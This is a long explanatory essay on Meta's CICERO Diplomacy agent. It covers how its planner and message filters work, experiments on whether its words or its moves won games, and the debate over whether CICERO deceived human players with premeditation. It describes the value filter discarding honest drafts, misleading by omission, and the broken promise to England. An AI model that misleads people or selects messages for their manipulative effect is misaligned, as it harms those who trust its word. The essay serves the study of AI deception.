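MetaAI_Official described broken promises as changes of mind, and wrote that CICERO always gives its dialogue model the action it intends to take. People disagree about whether that explains every broken promise in CICERO's games.

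In the league, CICERO had to do all this in five-minute turns, so the team divided the work among several machines that ran independently. A separate machine handled the conversation with each player, and another updated the orders. A machine could reuse its plan for the next message if no reply had come, and it did not start over when some other player wrote. The plan behind a message to Italy and the plan behind Austria's orders could therefore come from separate calculations and might not agree.

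### What to ask of the other player

The intent also contains orders for the recipient. For a message from Austria to Italy, CICERO looks for Italian orders that would help Austria and that Italy might plausibly accept. It considers only orders that are at least a tenth as likely as Italy's most likely orders, according to both the planner and a separate model that predicts which orders people would talk about at that point in the conversation. Of these, CICERO picks the orders that give it the highest expected score.

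The following numbers are invented, but they show how this works when Austria wants to move from Vienna into Bohemia:

| Italy's orders | Planner | Model of human talk | Austria's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Bulgaria, support Austria into Bohemia | 20% | 30% | 0.19 |
| Attack Bulgaria, hold in Tyrolia | 50% | 40% | 0.17 |
| Attack Bulgaria, move from Tyrolia into Vienna | 15% | 1% | 0.10 |
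| Hold in Greece, support Austria into Bohemia | 2% | 10% | 0.20 |

The last row would suit Austria best, but the planner gives it only 2%, below the cut-off of 5%, because Italy would get nothing in return for helping. The move into Vienna is a real danger, but it fails the second test, since people seldom discuss such a move with the player they are about to attack. Of the other two rows, the first is better for Austria. CICERO therefore writes its message as if Italy were going to attack Bulgaria and support the move into Bohemia, and the language model may phrase this as a request.

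The planner's predictions favour orders that benefit the player giving them, so this method tends to produce offers that both sides can accept. However, CICERO only needs a deal that Italy might accept and does not try to find the best one for Italy.

The intent covers orders through the next turn on which units move, but the planner doesn't choose those later orders. The model of what people would talk about generates them, starting from the current plan. The team did this to save time and because the next position was too uncertain for careful planning to help much. So when CICERO writes that it will help Italy next spring, the planner has not calculated whether helping Italy would be a good idea. When spring comes, the planner starts afresh, and the old promise affects its choices only through the anchor policy.

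An intent covers only the orders of the two players in a conversation, but Diplomacy players also discuss other things, such as what a third player is planning, and choose how friendly to sound. The team considered richer intents that included other players' actions and the tone of a message, but these were harder to label and harder for the planner to choose, and they might have led the language model into situations unlike its training data. CICERO's remarks on subjects outside the intent come from imitation and are not guided by a plan.

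### When to write

Another model, trained on the timing of human messages, determines whether CICERO writes to a player at all. Its inputs include the board and the conversation but not CICERO's plan, so it can't withhold a message in order to conceal a planned attack. It may still reproduce the silence of human players who were about to attack.

The average player sends too few messages to be a good example for CICERO. The top 5% of players sent almost two and a half times as many per turn. The team therefore added rules for when CICERO should write. In the first two years of a game, it tried to write to everyone at the start of each turn. After that, it tried to write to any player with whom its first plan of the turn included a support, a convoy or a joint attack.

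### The filters

CICERO sent an average of 128 messages per game, and one absurd message could lose it an ally. It relied mainly on three kinds of filter to check its messages. Other filters blocked repeated or very short messages, insults, links and certain off-topic subjects.

The first kind of filter detected nonsense. The researchers damaged real messages, for example by changing Paris to Picardy, or by blanking out half the words and using a weaker model to fill the gaps. They then trained 16 classifiers to distinguish the damaged messages from the originals. One focused on numbers, because the dialogue model often miscounted armies or territories by one or two. A message failed if any of the 16 rated it above that classifier's threshold for nonsense.

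On a set of 362 messages that experts had marked, the filters caught 83% of the nonsense. In the league games, they rejected 53% of the messages the model wrote. Among messages of at least 30 characters, the median length fell by only 1.7%, which suggests that the filters did not leave CICERO with only safe, empty messages like "ok".

Some mistakes still got through. In a test game, CICERO, as Austria, asked Italy whether it could move an army to Venice. It later told Italy that it didn't like the move, and Italy, played by a member of the team, pointed out that CICERO had suggested it.

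The second kind of filter checked whether a message fitted CICERO's own orders. It used a model that predicts orders from conversation, and compared the probability of CICERO's planned orders with and without the new message. If CICERO is playing Austria and plans to support Italy from Serbia, the draft "Serbia has to hold this turn, sorry" lowers the probability of those orders. The filter rejected a message if the probability fell by more than 0.005.

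The team set this threshold using 1,013 messages from an early version of CICERO, only 20 of which contradicted their intents. The filter caught 13 of those 20 (65%), but with so few examples the true rate could be from about 43% to 82%. It also rejected about 240 (24%) of the messages that did fit their intents. An expert who reviewed the rejected messages from five other games thought that most were not clear contradictions, and that many were "generic waffle" that CICERO was better off not sending.

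Seven mismatches in roughly 760 accepted messages is slightly under 1%, or about one per game at the rate CICERO wrote messages. The filter checked only the sender's orders for the current turn, so it could not catch false statements about next year or about another player's plans.

The third kind of filter estimated how a message would affect CICERO's score. For each of eight drafts to Italy, CICERO added the draft to the conversation and used piKL to predict Italy's orders again. It then calculated how well its own planned orders would score against those predicted orders. If the best and worst drafts differed by at least 0.007 of the total score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, it discarded the worst three and picked one of the other five at random. The researchers set these limits so that the filter would act about 15% of the time.

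CICERO's developers added the filter because its honest messages sometimes revealed its plans. Suppose CICERO is playing Austria and plans to take Greece from Italy, and one of its draft messages tells Italy so. Italy would probably stay to defend Greece, and the attack would fail. The filter would give that draft a low value and probably discard it. It could allow a different draft that asks Italy about Turkey, since that would leave Italy unprepared for the attack. CICERO can therefore mislead by omission without writing anything false.

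Another of the eight drafts might falsely promise to support Italy into Bulgaria. The value filter would rate that draft highly because Italy would then leave Greece. The correspondence filter would have to reject it, because the promise makes Austria's planned attack look less likely. The value filter can therefore favor a useful falsehood that the correspondence filter should reject, and the correspondence filter missed about a third of the mismatches in its test.

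Experts compared messages that the value filter had kept with ones it had discarded in 127 situations. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, which is only somewhat better than chance. Goff told Vice, without giving figures, that CICERO performed better when it was more truthful, although it then more often told people that it was about to attack them.

### Which parts aim at the listener

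Much of what CICERO writes is there because people write that way. Only some of its parts choose messages for their effect on the person who reads them:

| Part of CICERO | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Dialogue model | Imitates human messages |
| Decision whether to write | Imitates human timing, with some fixed rules |
| CICERO's own orders | Maximises its score against the orders it predicts, with a small bonus for human-like play |
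| Recipient's orders for this turn | Picks what helps CICERO most, among orders a person might accept and discuss |
| Both players' later orders | Imitates the plans people talk about |
| Nonsense filters | Reject messages that look unlike real human ones |
| Correspondence filter | Rejects messages that make CICERO's planned orders look less likely |
| Value filter | Rejects messages whose predicted effect on the recipient hurts CICERO's score |

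CICERO optimises the listener's behaviour at two points, when it chooses what to ask for and when it applies the value filter. Brown and colleagues describe the correspondence filter as a third because it favours messages that reinforce the other player's belief in what CICERO is about to do, but it does so whether or not that belief helps CICERO.

CICERO's dialogue model learned how to phrase messages, such as a reassuring "Sure thing!" to Italy, from messages people had written to each other. Unlike the programs in *Deal or No Deal?*, it did not learn from its scores which words worked on a partner, because simulating whole conversations during self-play would have required a very large amount of computation.

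CICERO also looks less far ahead in a conversation than those programs did. Its value filter predicts Italy's orders directly from a draft message, without modeling Italy's possible replies or how the next message could build on them. CICERO cannot plan a series of messages that gradually wins someone over, though it may still produce one by imitating people who planned theirs.

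## Whether CICERO's words or its moves won its games

From August to October 2022, CICERO played 40 games with five-minute turns in an online league, against 82 people. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it averaged 25.8% of the score, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. The second number follows from the first, since the six opponents in each game split the remaining 74.2%. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%, so CICERO scored about 1.8 times that.

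Nine people had higher average scores than CICERO, but six had played only one game. Among participants who played more than once, CICERO came fourth out of 46, in the top 10%. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second to someone who averaged 35% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game, 21-participant tournament within the league.

### Why the score can't settle it

CICERO used the same planner and the same way of talking in all 40 games, so its results don't show what either would have achieved without the other. For example, if CICERO plays Austria and takes Greece from Italy, its score is the same whether Italy left Greece open because it believed CICERO's promise of support, or had planned to leave anyway and CICERO predicted this correctly.

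The two versions of Diplodocus, the agent that can't send messages, averaged 26% and 27% against people in no-press games, about as well as CICERO did. A planner of this kind can therefore score that highly without words. But everyone is silent in no-press games, whereas a silent player in CICERO's league would have faced six people who could make deals with one another.

In human games, negotiation is weakly correlated with success. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label players' messages with eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used a tactic more in a given year tended to gain more supply centres that year, with correlations ranging from 0.13 to 0.24. Discussing moves had the highest correlation, but it still accounts for less than 6%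 of the variation in gains. Success may also lead to more negotiation, since a player whose attack is going well has more to discuss and more people who want to discuss it.

Bakhtin and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of talk. They took positions from the league games and compared the orders CICERO gave after talking with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had written. Effective supports between CICERO and another player would have averaged 1.1 per game with the earlier orders, and averaged 1.5 with the later ones. Cases where one of them supported a move the other actually made rose from 2.1 to 2.6. Human players in the same games averaged 1.7 effective supports and 3.5 supports for moves actually made.

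Conversation helped CICERO coordinate, though people coordinated better. But these figures don't show whether CICERO persuaded its partners to follow a plan or learned what they were going to do and chose its own orders to fit.

### Taking the words away

Bakhtin and colleagues also removed or changed CICERO's messages in simulated games to see how its score changed. Each line-up had one agent of one type among six of another, and most line-ups played 280 games. The six opponents were copies of CICERO in some line-ups and imitators in others, which copied human orders and messages and did no planning.

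| The lone agent | Score among six imitators | Score among six CICEROs |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| CICERO, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| CICERO without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| CICERO, silent | 13.7% | not tested |
| CICERO, silent and ignoring messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |

Against the imitators, CICERO's score fell by more than half when it sent no messages and rose a great deal when it sent more. The content of its messages hardly mattered, since CICERO did slightly better without the intents and filters meant to keep them sensible. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that in human games, people who exchange many friendly messages usually treat each other well. The imitators had learned this pattern, so they acted friendly toward any player who wrote to them a lot. The researchers concluded that such opponents are a poor test of dialogue.

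Copies of CICERO were less easily swayed, and writing to them more often made almost no difference. But the version that neither sent nor read messages scored about a quarter lower. Some of that drop may come from not reading the other players' messages, so it doesn't show how much CICERO gained by sending its own.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), who had no part in building CICERO, took this further in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of CICERO. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could talk and the other four could not. The talkers wrote ordinary English in 60 games. In another 60, only messages about game actions got through. In the last 60, the talkers sent random messages from earlier games, matched by sender, recipient and year but otherwise unrelated to the position.

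The group then estimated how many supply centres each power and each kind of message was worth. Playing France was worth 2.8 centres more than playing Russia, the median power (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.6). Messages limited to game actions, the best kind, were worth 0.2 centres more than random messages (−0.5 to 0.9). On this evidence, the power CICERO drew affected its results far more than its messages did.

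Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that tactics drive CICERO's performance. Their experiment makes a large benefit from message content unlikely, at least between copies of CICERO. But the interval includes a benefit of almost one centre, and in the four-way finish described earlier, one extra centre added 6.9 points to the leader's score. The experiment also used random messages instead of silence as the comparison, so it can't detect any advantage from simply writing to another player.

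Copies of CICERO also have less need to talk than people do, because they share a planner and an anchor policy and so should be able to predict each other fairly well without messages. In these games, each talker also had only two others to talk to. People plan differently and expect answers to their questions, so sending them a random message could do real damage.

### Persuasion as a change of orders

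To test CICERO's words on people, Wongkamjan and colleagues needed a definition of persuasion that they could count. In their definition, a player is persuaded if they planned one order, someone asked them for another, and they then gave the order that the other player had asked for. If player *i* suggests the order $a_{\text{msg}}^{i \to j}$ to player *j*, then

$$\text{Per} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_{\text{msg}}^{i \to j} \in A_{\text{final}}^{j} \text{ and } a_{\text{msg}}^{i \to j} \notin A_{\text{intent}}^{j} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

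Here $A_{\text{intent}}^{j}$ is the set of orders that player *j* planned before the conversation, and $A_{\text{final}}^{j}$ is the set that *j* gave at the end of the turn.

Suppose Italy plans to keep its army in Greece. Austria suggests attacking Bulgaria, and Italy orders the attack. By this definition, Austria has persuaded Italy. If Italy had planned the attack from the start, and Austria's promise of support only kept it from backing out, the definition counts no persuasion. It also credits Austria even if Italy changed its orders because of something Russia wrote.

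A *broken commitment* is simpler to define, because it doesn't depend on anyone's earlier plans. Player *i* tells player *j* that it will give an order, and then doesn't:

$$\text{BC} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_{\text{msg}}^{i \to j} \notin A_{\text{final}}^{i} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as a commitment too. The formula takes no account of why the player did something else.

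Both formulas take orders as input, but players write to each other in English. The researchers therefore hand-annotated 8,878 utterances from human games and used them to train a parser, which turns a sentence into a structured description of the actions it mentions. About half of the utterances mentioned no action, and only 598 described one completely. The rest left something out, such as which unit would move or what the speaker was agreeing to.

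### Two dozen games with people

The group then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of CICERO in the remaining seats. They recruited the players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them beforehand that a computer would be playing. Turns lasted ten minutes. Before each round of talks, people entered the orders they planned to give, and the researchers logged CICERO's own plans.

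CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. It finished with more centres on average than people did as each of the seven powers, but the gap varied. As Austria, CICERO averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0. As Italy, CICERO averaged 4.1 and people averaged 3.9.

People and CICERO tried to persuade each other about equally often, in around 8% of their messages, but people succeeded more often:

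| Sender and recipient | Messages | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| CICERO to person | 6,960 | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 7.0% | 0.6% |

A person's suggestion was about twice as likely as one of CICERO's to change another person's orders. Copies of CICERO still changed a person's orders an estimated 60 times over the 24 games, or two or three times per game.

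Part of the gap may come from the players knowing that they were facing a program, rather than from how well CICERO argued. Bakhtin and colleagues had kept this from the players in their league, partly because they expected that knowing it would change how willing people were to cooperate. CICERO's design may also lower its success rate, because CICERO asks for orders that the other player is already fairly likely to give. If the player was planning to give them anyway, the request can't count as persuasion.

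The figures also describe a 2022 program with a small language model. Later agents use much larger general models, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) includes a test of how well such models persuade one another.

Jonathan May, a member of the group, was blunter about CICERO's messages in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024): "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage." He added that the messages don't reflect what CICERO is actually doing. This claim is hard to reconcile with the group's results, in which CICERO broke fewer commitments per message than people did. His criticism may apply better to CICERO's remarks about alliances and long-term plans, which its planner doesn't control.

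### Broken commitments and lies

The counts of broken commitments are rough. Experts who checked 4,792 messages found 28 broken commitments. The detector had caught 20 of them but had also flagged 19 messages that didn't break one, so about half of the broken commitments in the table may be errors. In one case, Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy answered, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged." The parser treated this as a promise to move to Serbia. The experts' results combine messages from people and CICERO, so they don't show whether such errors were equally common in both.

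The detector also misses promises that don't name an order. In one game, CICERO, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to the human playing Italy. The human answered "Of course!" but was deceiving CICERO, and the detector had no order to check.

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted 842 messages that players had marked as lies in 12 earlier games between people. Only 286 were about moves. The others included false excuses and pretended loyalty. A method that compares messages with orders would miss about two-thirds of these lies.

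In the games with CICERO, people also labelled each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral. They marked 318 as lies, 273 of them to CICERO and 45 to other people. That is about 5.3% of their messages to CICERO and 2.0% of their messages to each other, so they lied to CICERO between two and three times as often. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 3.7% and 0.6%, a sixfold difference, because they divide both counts by all 7,395 messages that people sent. They suggest that players thought CICERO wouldn't hold a grudge. CICERO didn't label its own messages, so there is no comparable figure for it.

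Lies and broken commitments overlapped little. In a sample of 1,611 messages from people, experts considered 16 deceptive, and the senders had marked only three of those as lies. The senders had also marked 72 other messages as lies that the experts did not consider deceptive. In one game, a human playing England wrote, "Yeah I am holding London", marked the message as true, and then moved the army to Edinburgh. The player may have changed their mind.

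CICERO's low rate of broken commitments is weak evidence that it was honest, because it could mislead people in ways the detector would miss. A broken commitment also doesn't show that CICERO had planned to break it, since that depends on its plan when it wrote the message.

Players marked 14.4% of the messages they received from CICERO as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. But they caught only five of the 45 lies that people told each other. They also marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but the senders had labeled 157 of those as truthful. Because players detected lies so poorly, their suspicions of CICERO are better evidence of how it came across than of how honest it was.

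### Telling CICERO from a person

In the 2022 league, no in-game message suggested that anyone thought they were playing with a program. One player mentioned a suspicion in a chat after a game, but this did not expose the program. People in the later games knew to look for an AI, and the researchers asked them to guess which other players were AI.

Wongkamjan and colleagues scored the guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of a player's accusations that were right with the share of the AI players they found, and has a maximum of 1. The average was 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end of the game. People who had never played against CICERO reached 0.77. The researchers conclude that CICERO can no longer pass as human once people know such programs exist.

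The final score is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of each person's opponents were copies of CICERO. If a correctly identified CICERO counts as a hit, calling every opponent a bot would also have scored about 0.8. The score's rise during the game may mean that players learned to recognise CICERO, or only that they became more willing to call anyone a bot. Finding one CICERO among five other people, as in the league, would be much harder.

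### CICERO as an adviser

Much of the same group later used a design that separates CICERO's words from its moves more directly. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) gave people CICERO's suggestions as advice. In 12 games with 41 players, some of whom had never played Diplomacy, the researchers randomly assigned each player on every turn to see suggested orders, suggested messages, both or neither.

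Players gained the most centres on turns when they saw both suggested orders and suggested messages, and suggested orders alone helped a little. Players who saw no advice did slightly worse, by about 0.05 centres per turn, and suggested messages alone were also associated with worse results. CICERO's messages therefore seem to have been useful only alongside the orders they were meant to support.

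However, the players rarely used the messages as written. Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested orders but only 6.3% of the suggested messages, and experienced players accepted 6.4% of the orders and 3.4% of the messages. Many players reworded parts of CICERO's messages instead, so the experiment mostly measures what people did after reading its advice.

Sometimes the human players had a better idea than CICERO of whom to talk to. In one game, a person playing Italy had just taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. When Russia asked about the attack, CICERO suggested replies such as "I thought you were lying". The player ignored them and instead wrote to Turkey, which had a unit next to Warsaw. Turkey agreed to support the Italian army there, and Italy kept the city.

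Together, these experiments suggest that CICERO owed most of its success to choosing good orders, and that its messages helped mainly when they got another player to give orders that fit with its own. How much the messages helped against people is still uncertain, because none of the experiments tested a silent CICERO against people who could talk to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a similar test, in which CICERO would play five to ten more games against people with its messages limited to game actions, to see whether it would still win as often.

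## Whether CICERO deceived with premeditation

Counting CICERO's broken promises can't show whether it planned to keep them when it made them. One of Meta's researchers said publicly that it always did. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disagree in *AI Deception*, a survey published in the journal *Patterns* in 2024. They read records of CICERO's games and concluded that it had sometimes planned the betrayal before making the promise.

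The main example cited as premeditated deception is a turn in which CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England, then promised England support. England clearly ended up with a false idea of what France would do. The remaining dispute is about which orders CICERO was planning when it made the promise, and how much that matters.

### Lying, deceiving and changing one's mind

Diplomacy players call a betrayal a "stab", but a stab can come about in several ways. In these examples, Austria is again dealing with Italy over Bulgaria:

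| Act | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Saying something one believes to be false | Austria has ordered its Serbian army into Greece and writes, "Serbia is supporting you" |
| Deceiving | Causing a false belief, with or without a false statement | Austria has ordered the same attack and asks Italy where it wants to go after Bulgaria, so that Italy takes the support for granted |
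| Withholding | Leaving out something the listener would want to know | Austria expects Russia to cut its support and doesn't mention it |
| Betraying | Acting against someone who relies on one's word | Austria takes Greece after promising to help in Bulgaria |
| Changing one's mind | Dropping a plan one really had | Austria orders the support, learns that Russia is heading for Budapest, and sends the army there instead |

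A lie to the Italian player deceives only if that player believes it. A player who betrays Italy may have lied earlier or simply had a change of mind, and the Italian player usually can't tell which.

*AI Deception* (2023), an earlier version of the survey by the same group, gives two philosophical definitions of lying in an appendix. Under the traditional definition, a person lies by saying something they believe to be false, intending the listener to believe it. The philosopher Roy Sorensen leaves out the intention and defines lying as asserting something one does not believe. Both definitions depend on the speaker's beliefs at the time, so if Austria had ordered the support when it said so, it didn't lie, whatever it did later.

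Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, apply a similar idea to AI agents. An agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that the agent doesn't believe. They define intention by behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if it would have acted differently had the effect been certain to happen anyway. For example, if Austria would have sent Italy the same friendly message even if Italy had been certain to leave Greece, then Austria did not intend the message to get Italy out of Greece.

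Park and colleagues try to avoid questions about what a program believes or wants, because they are hard to answer. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. Their test is whether a program regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human. They concede that "systematic" is subjective, and treat the definition as a guide more than a strict standard.

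Defining deception by behaviour is a reasonable way to define a risk, since the person playing England suffers the same loss whatever goes on inside CICERO. But "premeditated" is a claim about what CICERO was planning and when, which that definition can't establish. To show that CICERO never intended to keep a promise, Park and colleagues need evidence about its plans.

Evidence of premeditation is easier to define for CICERO than for most programs. Whatever one thinks about its beliefs, CICERO conditions each message on a set of planned orders, called its intent. The 2023 version of *AI Deception* defends functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system. A functionalist could reasonably treat the planned orders as CICERO's intention, because they influence both what it writes and what its units do.

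### Asking players whether they lied

Researchers can ask human players whether they are lying. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues (2020) had Diplomacy players label each message as truthful or a lie when they sent it, while recipients recorded whether they believed it. Bakhtin and colleagues count 17,000 messages in the collection. The lies from 12 human games mentioned earlier come from it and make up about one message in twenty.

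Because players label a message before anyone sees the orders, the labels distinguish lies from changes of mind. A player who promises support in good faith and later attacks has broken a commitment but hasn't labeled the promise a lie.

Outsiders find it hard to tell from a transcript whether CICERO planned to deceive. In the later games between people and CICERO, experts and senders rarely agreed on which messages were lies. Park and colleagues likewise had to infer CICERO's intentions from its messages and orders.

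Wongkamjan and colleagues, in *Should I Trust You?*, add a way to estimate motive. To find proposals where deception is likely, they try to measure what a deceiver would gain and the victim would lose, using a reward model from CICERO that estimates how good a position is for each player. In the Bulgarian example, Italy gains a centre if Austria keeps its promise, but Austria gains one only by breaking it, so Italy has reason to be suspicious. If Austria had instead promised to stay out of a province it couldn't reach, it would have gained nothing by lying.

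Such a score shows that a lie would pay, but not that anyone told one. Honest players make tempting offers too.

### What Meta claimed

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled CICERO's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, went further on Twitter, writing that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". He added that it sometimes changes its plans.

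A few bad cases can't refute a claim qualified by "largely". CICERO sent 5,277 messages in the league, and Park and colleagues describe one case of premeditated deception in their main text and two more in a supplement. They don't claim to have found every case, so these three don't show whether premeditated deception was common or rare.

Lewis's "all" is much easier to refute. In his own team's paper, Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. But they present these as mistakes, alongside messages that were simply bad strategy, and don't discuss whether such a message might help CICERO by misleading an opponent.

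Park and colleagues take Lewis to have claimed that CICERO would never intentionally attack its allies, which is not quite what he said. A program can match every message to its current plan and still attack an ally once the plan changes. Evidence of a betrayal is therefore not enough to prove him wrong without evidence that a message did not match CICERO's plan when CICERO sent it.

### France's promise to England

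According to Space Daily, which carried a report by the news agency AFP, the players of England and Germany were both human. In the published version of the survey, Park and colleagues describe the turn as follows:

1. France and Germany agreed on a "Sealion", a joint attack on England named after Germany's plan to invade Britain in 1940. They decided to invade the North Sea.
2. France told England that it would cooperate, and that it would support an English move from the North Sea to Belgium.
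3. Once England was convinced, France reported back to Germany.
4. At the end of the turn, France attacked England in Belgium instead of supporting it.

*AI Deception* (Park and O'Gara, 2023), a short summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, adds some of the messages' wording. France first proposed that either it or Germany should invade the North Sea, and Germany agreed to do it. After reassuring England, France wrote to Germany, "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him."

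The accounts differ on what France promised. In the 2023 version of *AI Deception*, France said it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and the summary quotes a promise to "support the North Sea". In the published version, France offers to support a move out of the North Sea. If these accounts describe the same exchange, as they appear to, the confusion may come from Diplomacy shorthand, in which supporting "the North Sea" can mean helping the fleet there to stay or to leave.

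A promise to defend the North Sea would directly contradict the agreement with Germany, but a promise to help the fleet leave would not. This affects the whole argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

- France agreed with Germany to attack England.
- It promised England support after that.
- Having agreed to the attack, it was no longer planning to give the support.
- Therefore France never intended to keep its promise.

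Park and colleagues say that CICERO, playing France, can't have changed its mind, because it planned with Germany to betray England before it allied with England. But the messages show only that CICERO talked to Germany first. The claim that it had no plan to support England is an inference, and there are two reasons to doubt it.

France may have been planning to give England exactly the support it offered, because supporting England into Belgium would have helped the Sealion. The English fleet would have left the North Sea, and a German fleet could have moved in without a fight. France would still have misled England by withholding the German plan, since England would hardly have left the North Sea had it known, but the promise of support would not have been false.

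If France already planned to move into Belgium itself, it had a reason not to invite an English fleet there. It might still have invited the fleet in order to expose it to attack. A unit that tries to move and fails cannot receive support to hold, so a well-supported German attack could then have driven the fleet out of the North Sea. The orders alone don't show whether the invitation was a lure.

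The other reason is that CICERO's agreements are weaker evidence of its plans than a person's would be. Someone who has just agreed to a Sealion has probably decided to attack England. But CICERO replans after each message and gives its own past words very little weight, so its deal with Germany bound it no more firmly than its promise to England. It could have planned to attack England when it wrote to Germany, and to support England when it wrote to England half a minute later.

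The last message to Germany is harder to explain away. A person who wrote that England "thinks" France is supporting it would almost certainly mean that England was wrong. However, CICERO's dialogue model received both the conversation with England and the current plan as input, and it had been trained on messages from people who wrote such things while double-dealing. It could have produced that sentence even if CICERO had only just switched from planning to support England to planning to attack it. The message is therefore fairly good evidence of CICERO's plan after it reassured England, but much weaker evidence of its plan when it gave that reassurance.

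### Other explanations for the same messages

The simplest alternative is that CICERO changed its plan after making the promise. England's acceptance made an English move to Belgium more likely, which may have made an attack worth more than the support. The same thing happened in the earlier example where Italy's thanks led Austria to attack Greece. If this is the explanation, CICERO's records would show that it planned the support when it sent the promise and switched to an attack in a later plan, probably soon after England's reply.

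The promise may also have been out of date. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO's messages could lag slightly behind its other conversations, because a separate machine handled each one. CICERO took 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message, so its promise to England could have come from a plan made before Germany agreed to the invasion. This explanation is possible only if the two conversations took place within seconds of each other, and the times of the messages would show whether they did.

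CICERO may also have already been planning to attack when the dialogue model wrote a promise of support, and the filter that should have caught the mismatch may have missed it. Such errors are probably more common in betrayals. Bakhtin and colleagues note that hostile plans sometimes gave the dialogue model inputs unlike its training data, because people rarely tell their victims what is coming. The dialogue model also imitates people, who often write something reassuring when they are about to attack a neighbour.

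The filter rejected about 19% of the messages it checked in live games, but the team's small test can't show how well it handled betrayals.

CICERO's remarks about later turns are tied even less closely to its plans, because its planner doesn't choose the orders for those turns. It can promise help next year without having planned either to give it or to withhold it. This doesn't fit the published account of the England case, though, since France attacked at the end of the same turn.

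Finally, CICERO's value filter may have selected the promise for its effect on England. The filter might well have discarded a draft that hinted at the Sealion. If CICERO was planning to support England, discarding that draft would only have helped it conceal the German invasion. If it was planning to attack, the filter could have removed honest drafts and left a false promise among those that remained.

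That is the closest CICERO's published design comes to lying on purpose. The value filter also behaves as Ward and colleagues' test of intention requires. If England had been certain to give the same orders whatever France wrote, every draft would have had the same value, and the filter would have discarded none.

### What the records could settle

The most useful piece of evidence would be the intent behind the message that reassured England. The next most useful would be the other drafts, with their values. Together they would distinguish four possibilities:

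| CICERO's plan when it made the promise | What the value filter did | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Support England into Belgium | Nothing | A sincere promise that CICERO later broke |
| Support England into Belgium | Discarded drafts that revealed the German plan | A sincere promise that hid the invasion, which CICERO later broke |
| Attack England | Nothing | A false promise by mistake |
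| Attack England | Discarded more honest drafts | A false promise that survived because of its predicted effect on England |

A speaker deceives with premeditation when it gives an assurance it already plans to break, in order to gain from the listener's belief. Only the last row would clearly meet this definition. In the third row, CICERO would have gained from a false promise, but no part of the system had selected the promise for that purpose.

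Park and colleagues argue from the order of the messages rather than from the plan logged for each one. Bakhtin and colleagues released their code and a 52.7-megabyte archive of the data behind their figures and tables, but the archive's description doesn't mention a log of these plans.

Without a log, researchers could try to reconstruct CICERO's planning. Outside groups have run CICERO, so they could give it the same board and conversations, stop just before the promise, and have it plan several hundred times, since the planner's random sampling would make the results vary. If it planned to support England in nine runs out of ten, it would look likely that CICERO changed its plan later, but if it almost never did, the case for premeditation would be much stronger. Neither result would show what CICERO actually planned in the original game.

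The later games with people may offer a broader test, because the researchers who ran them logged CICERO's plans. If those logs cover the moments when it sent messages, anyone with access could count how often its promises disagreed with its plans. That count would be better evidence on Lewis's claim than any single story.

Meta's public response doesn't settle whether CICERO planned its betrayals. According to Space Daily, the company did not contest the claim of deception when AFP asked about it, but replied that CICERO was "purely a research project" and that it had no plans to use the work in its products. That reply is not an admission of premeditation, and it doesn't address what the program was planning when it wrote to England.

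### The demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia

Park and colleagues also describe two betrayals in which the evidence of planning is weaker. In one, CICERO, again playing France, agreed with England on a demilitarised zone, which both sides keep their units out of, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. The promise came before any known talk of an attack, so the order of the messages gives no reason to think that CICERO was already planning one when it made the promise.

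Peace offers are very common in Diplomacy. In one of the expert openings that Bakhtin and colleagues gave CICERO to imitate, Austria offers Germany two demilitarised zones. An agreement like this normally has to last for several turns, but CICERO's planner chose orders only for the current one. CICERO could therefore offer a lasting peace without planning either to keep it or to break it. This made CICERO an unreliable ally, but it is not evidence that CICERO planned to deceive.

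In the other case, CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement with Russia's human player. When the player asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then stab Austria.

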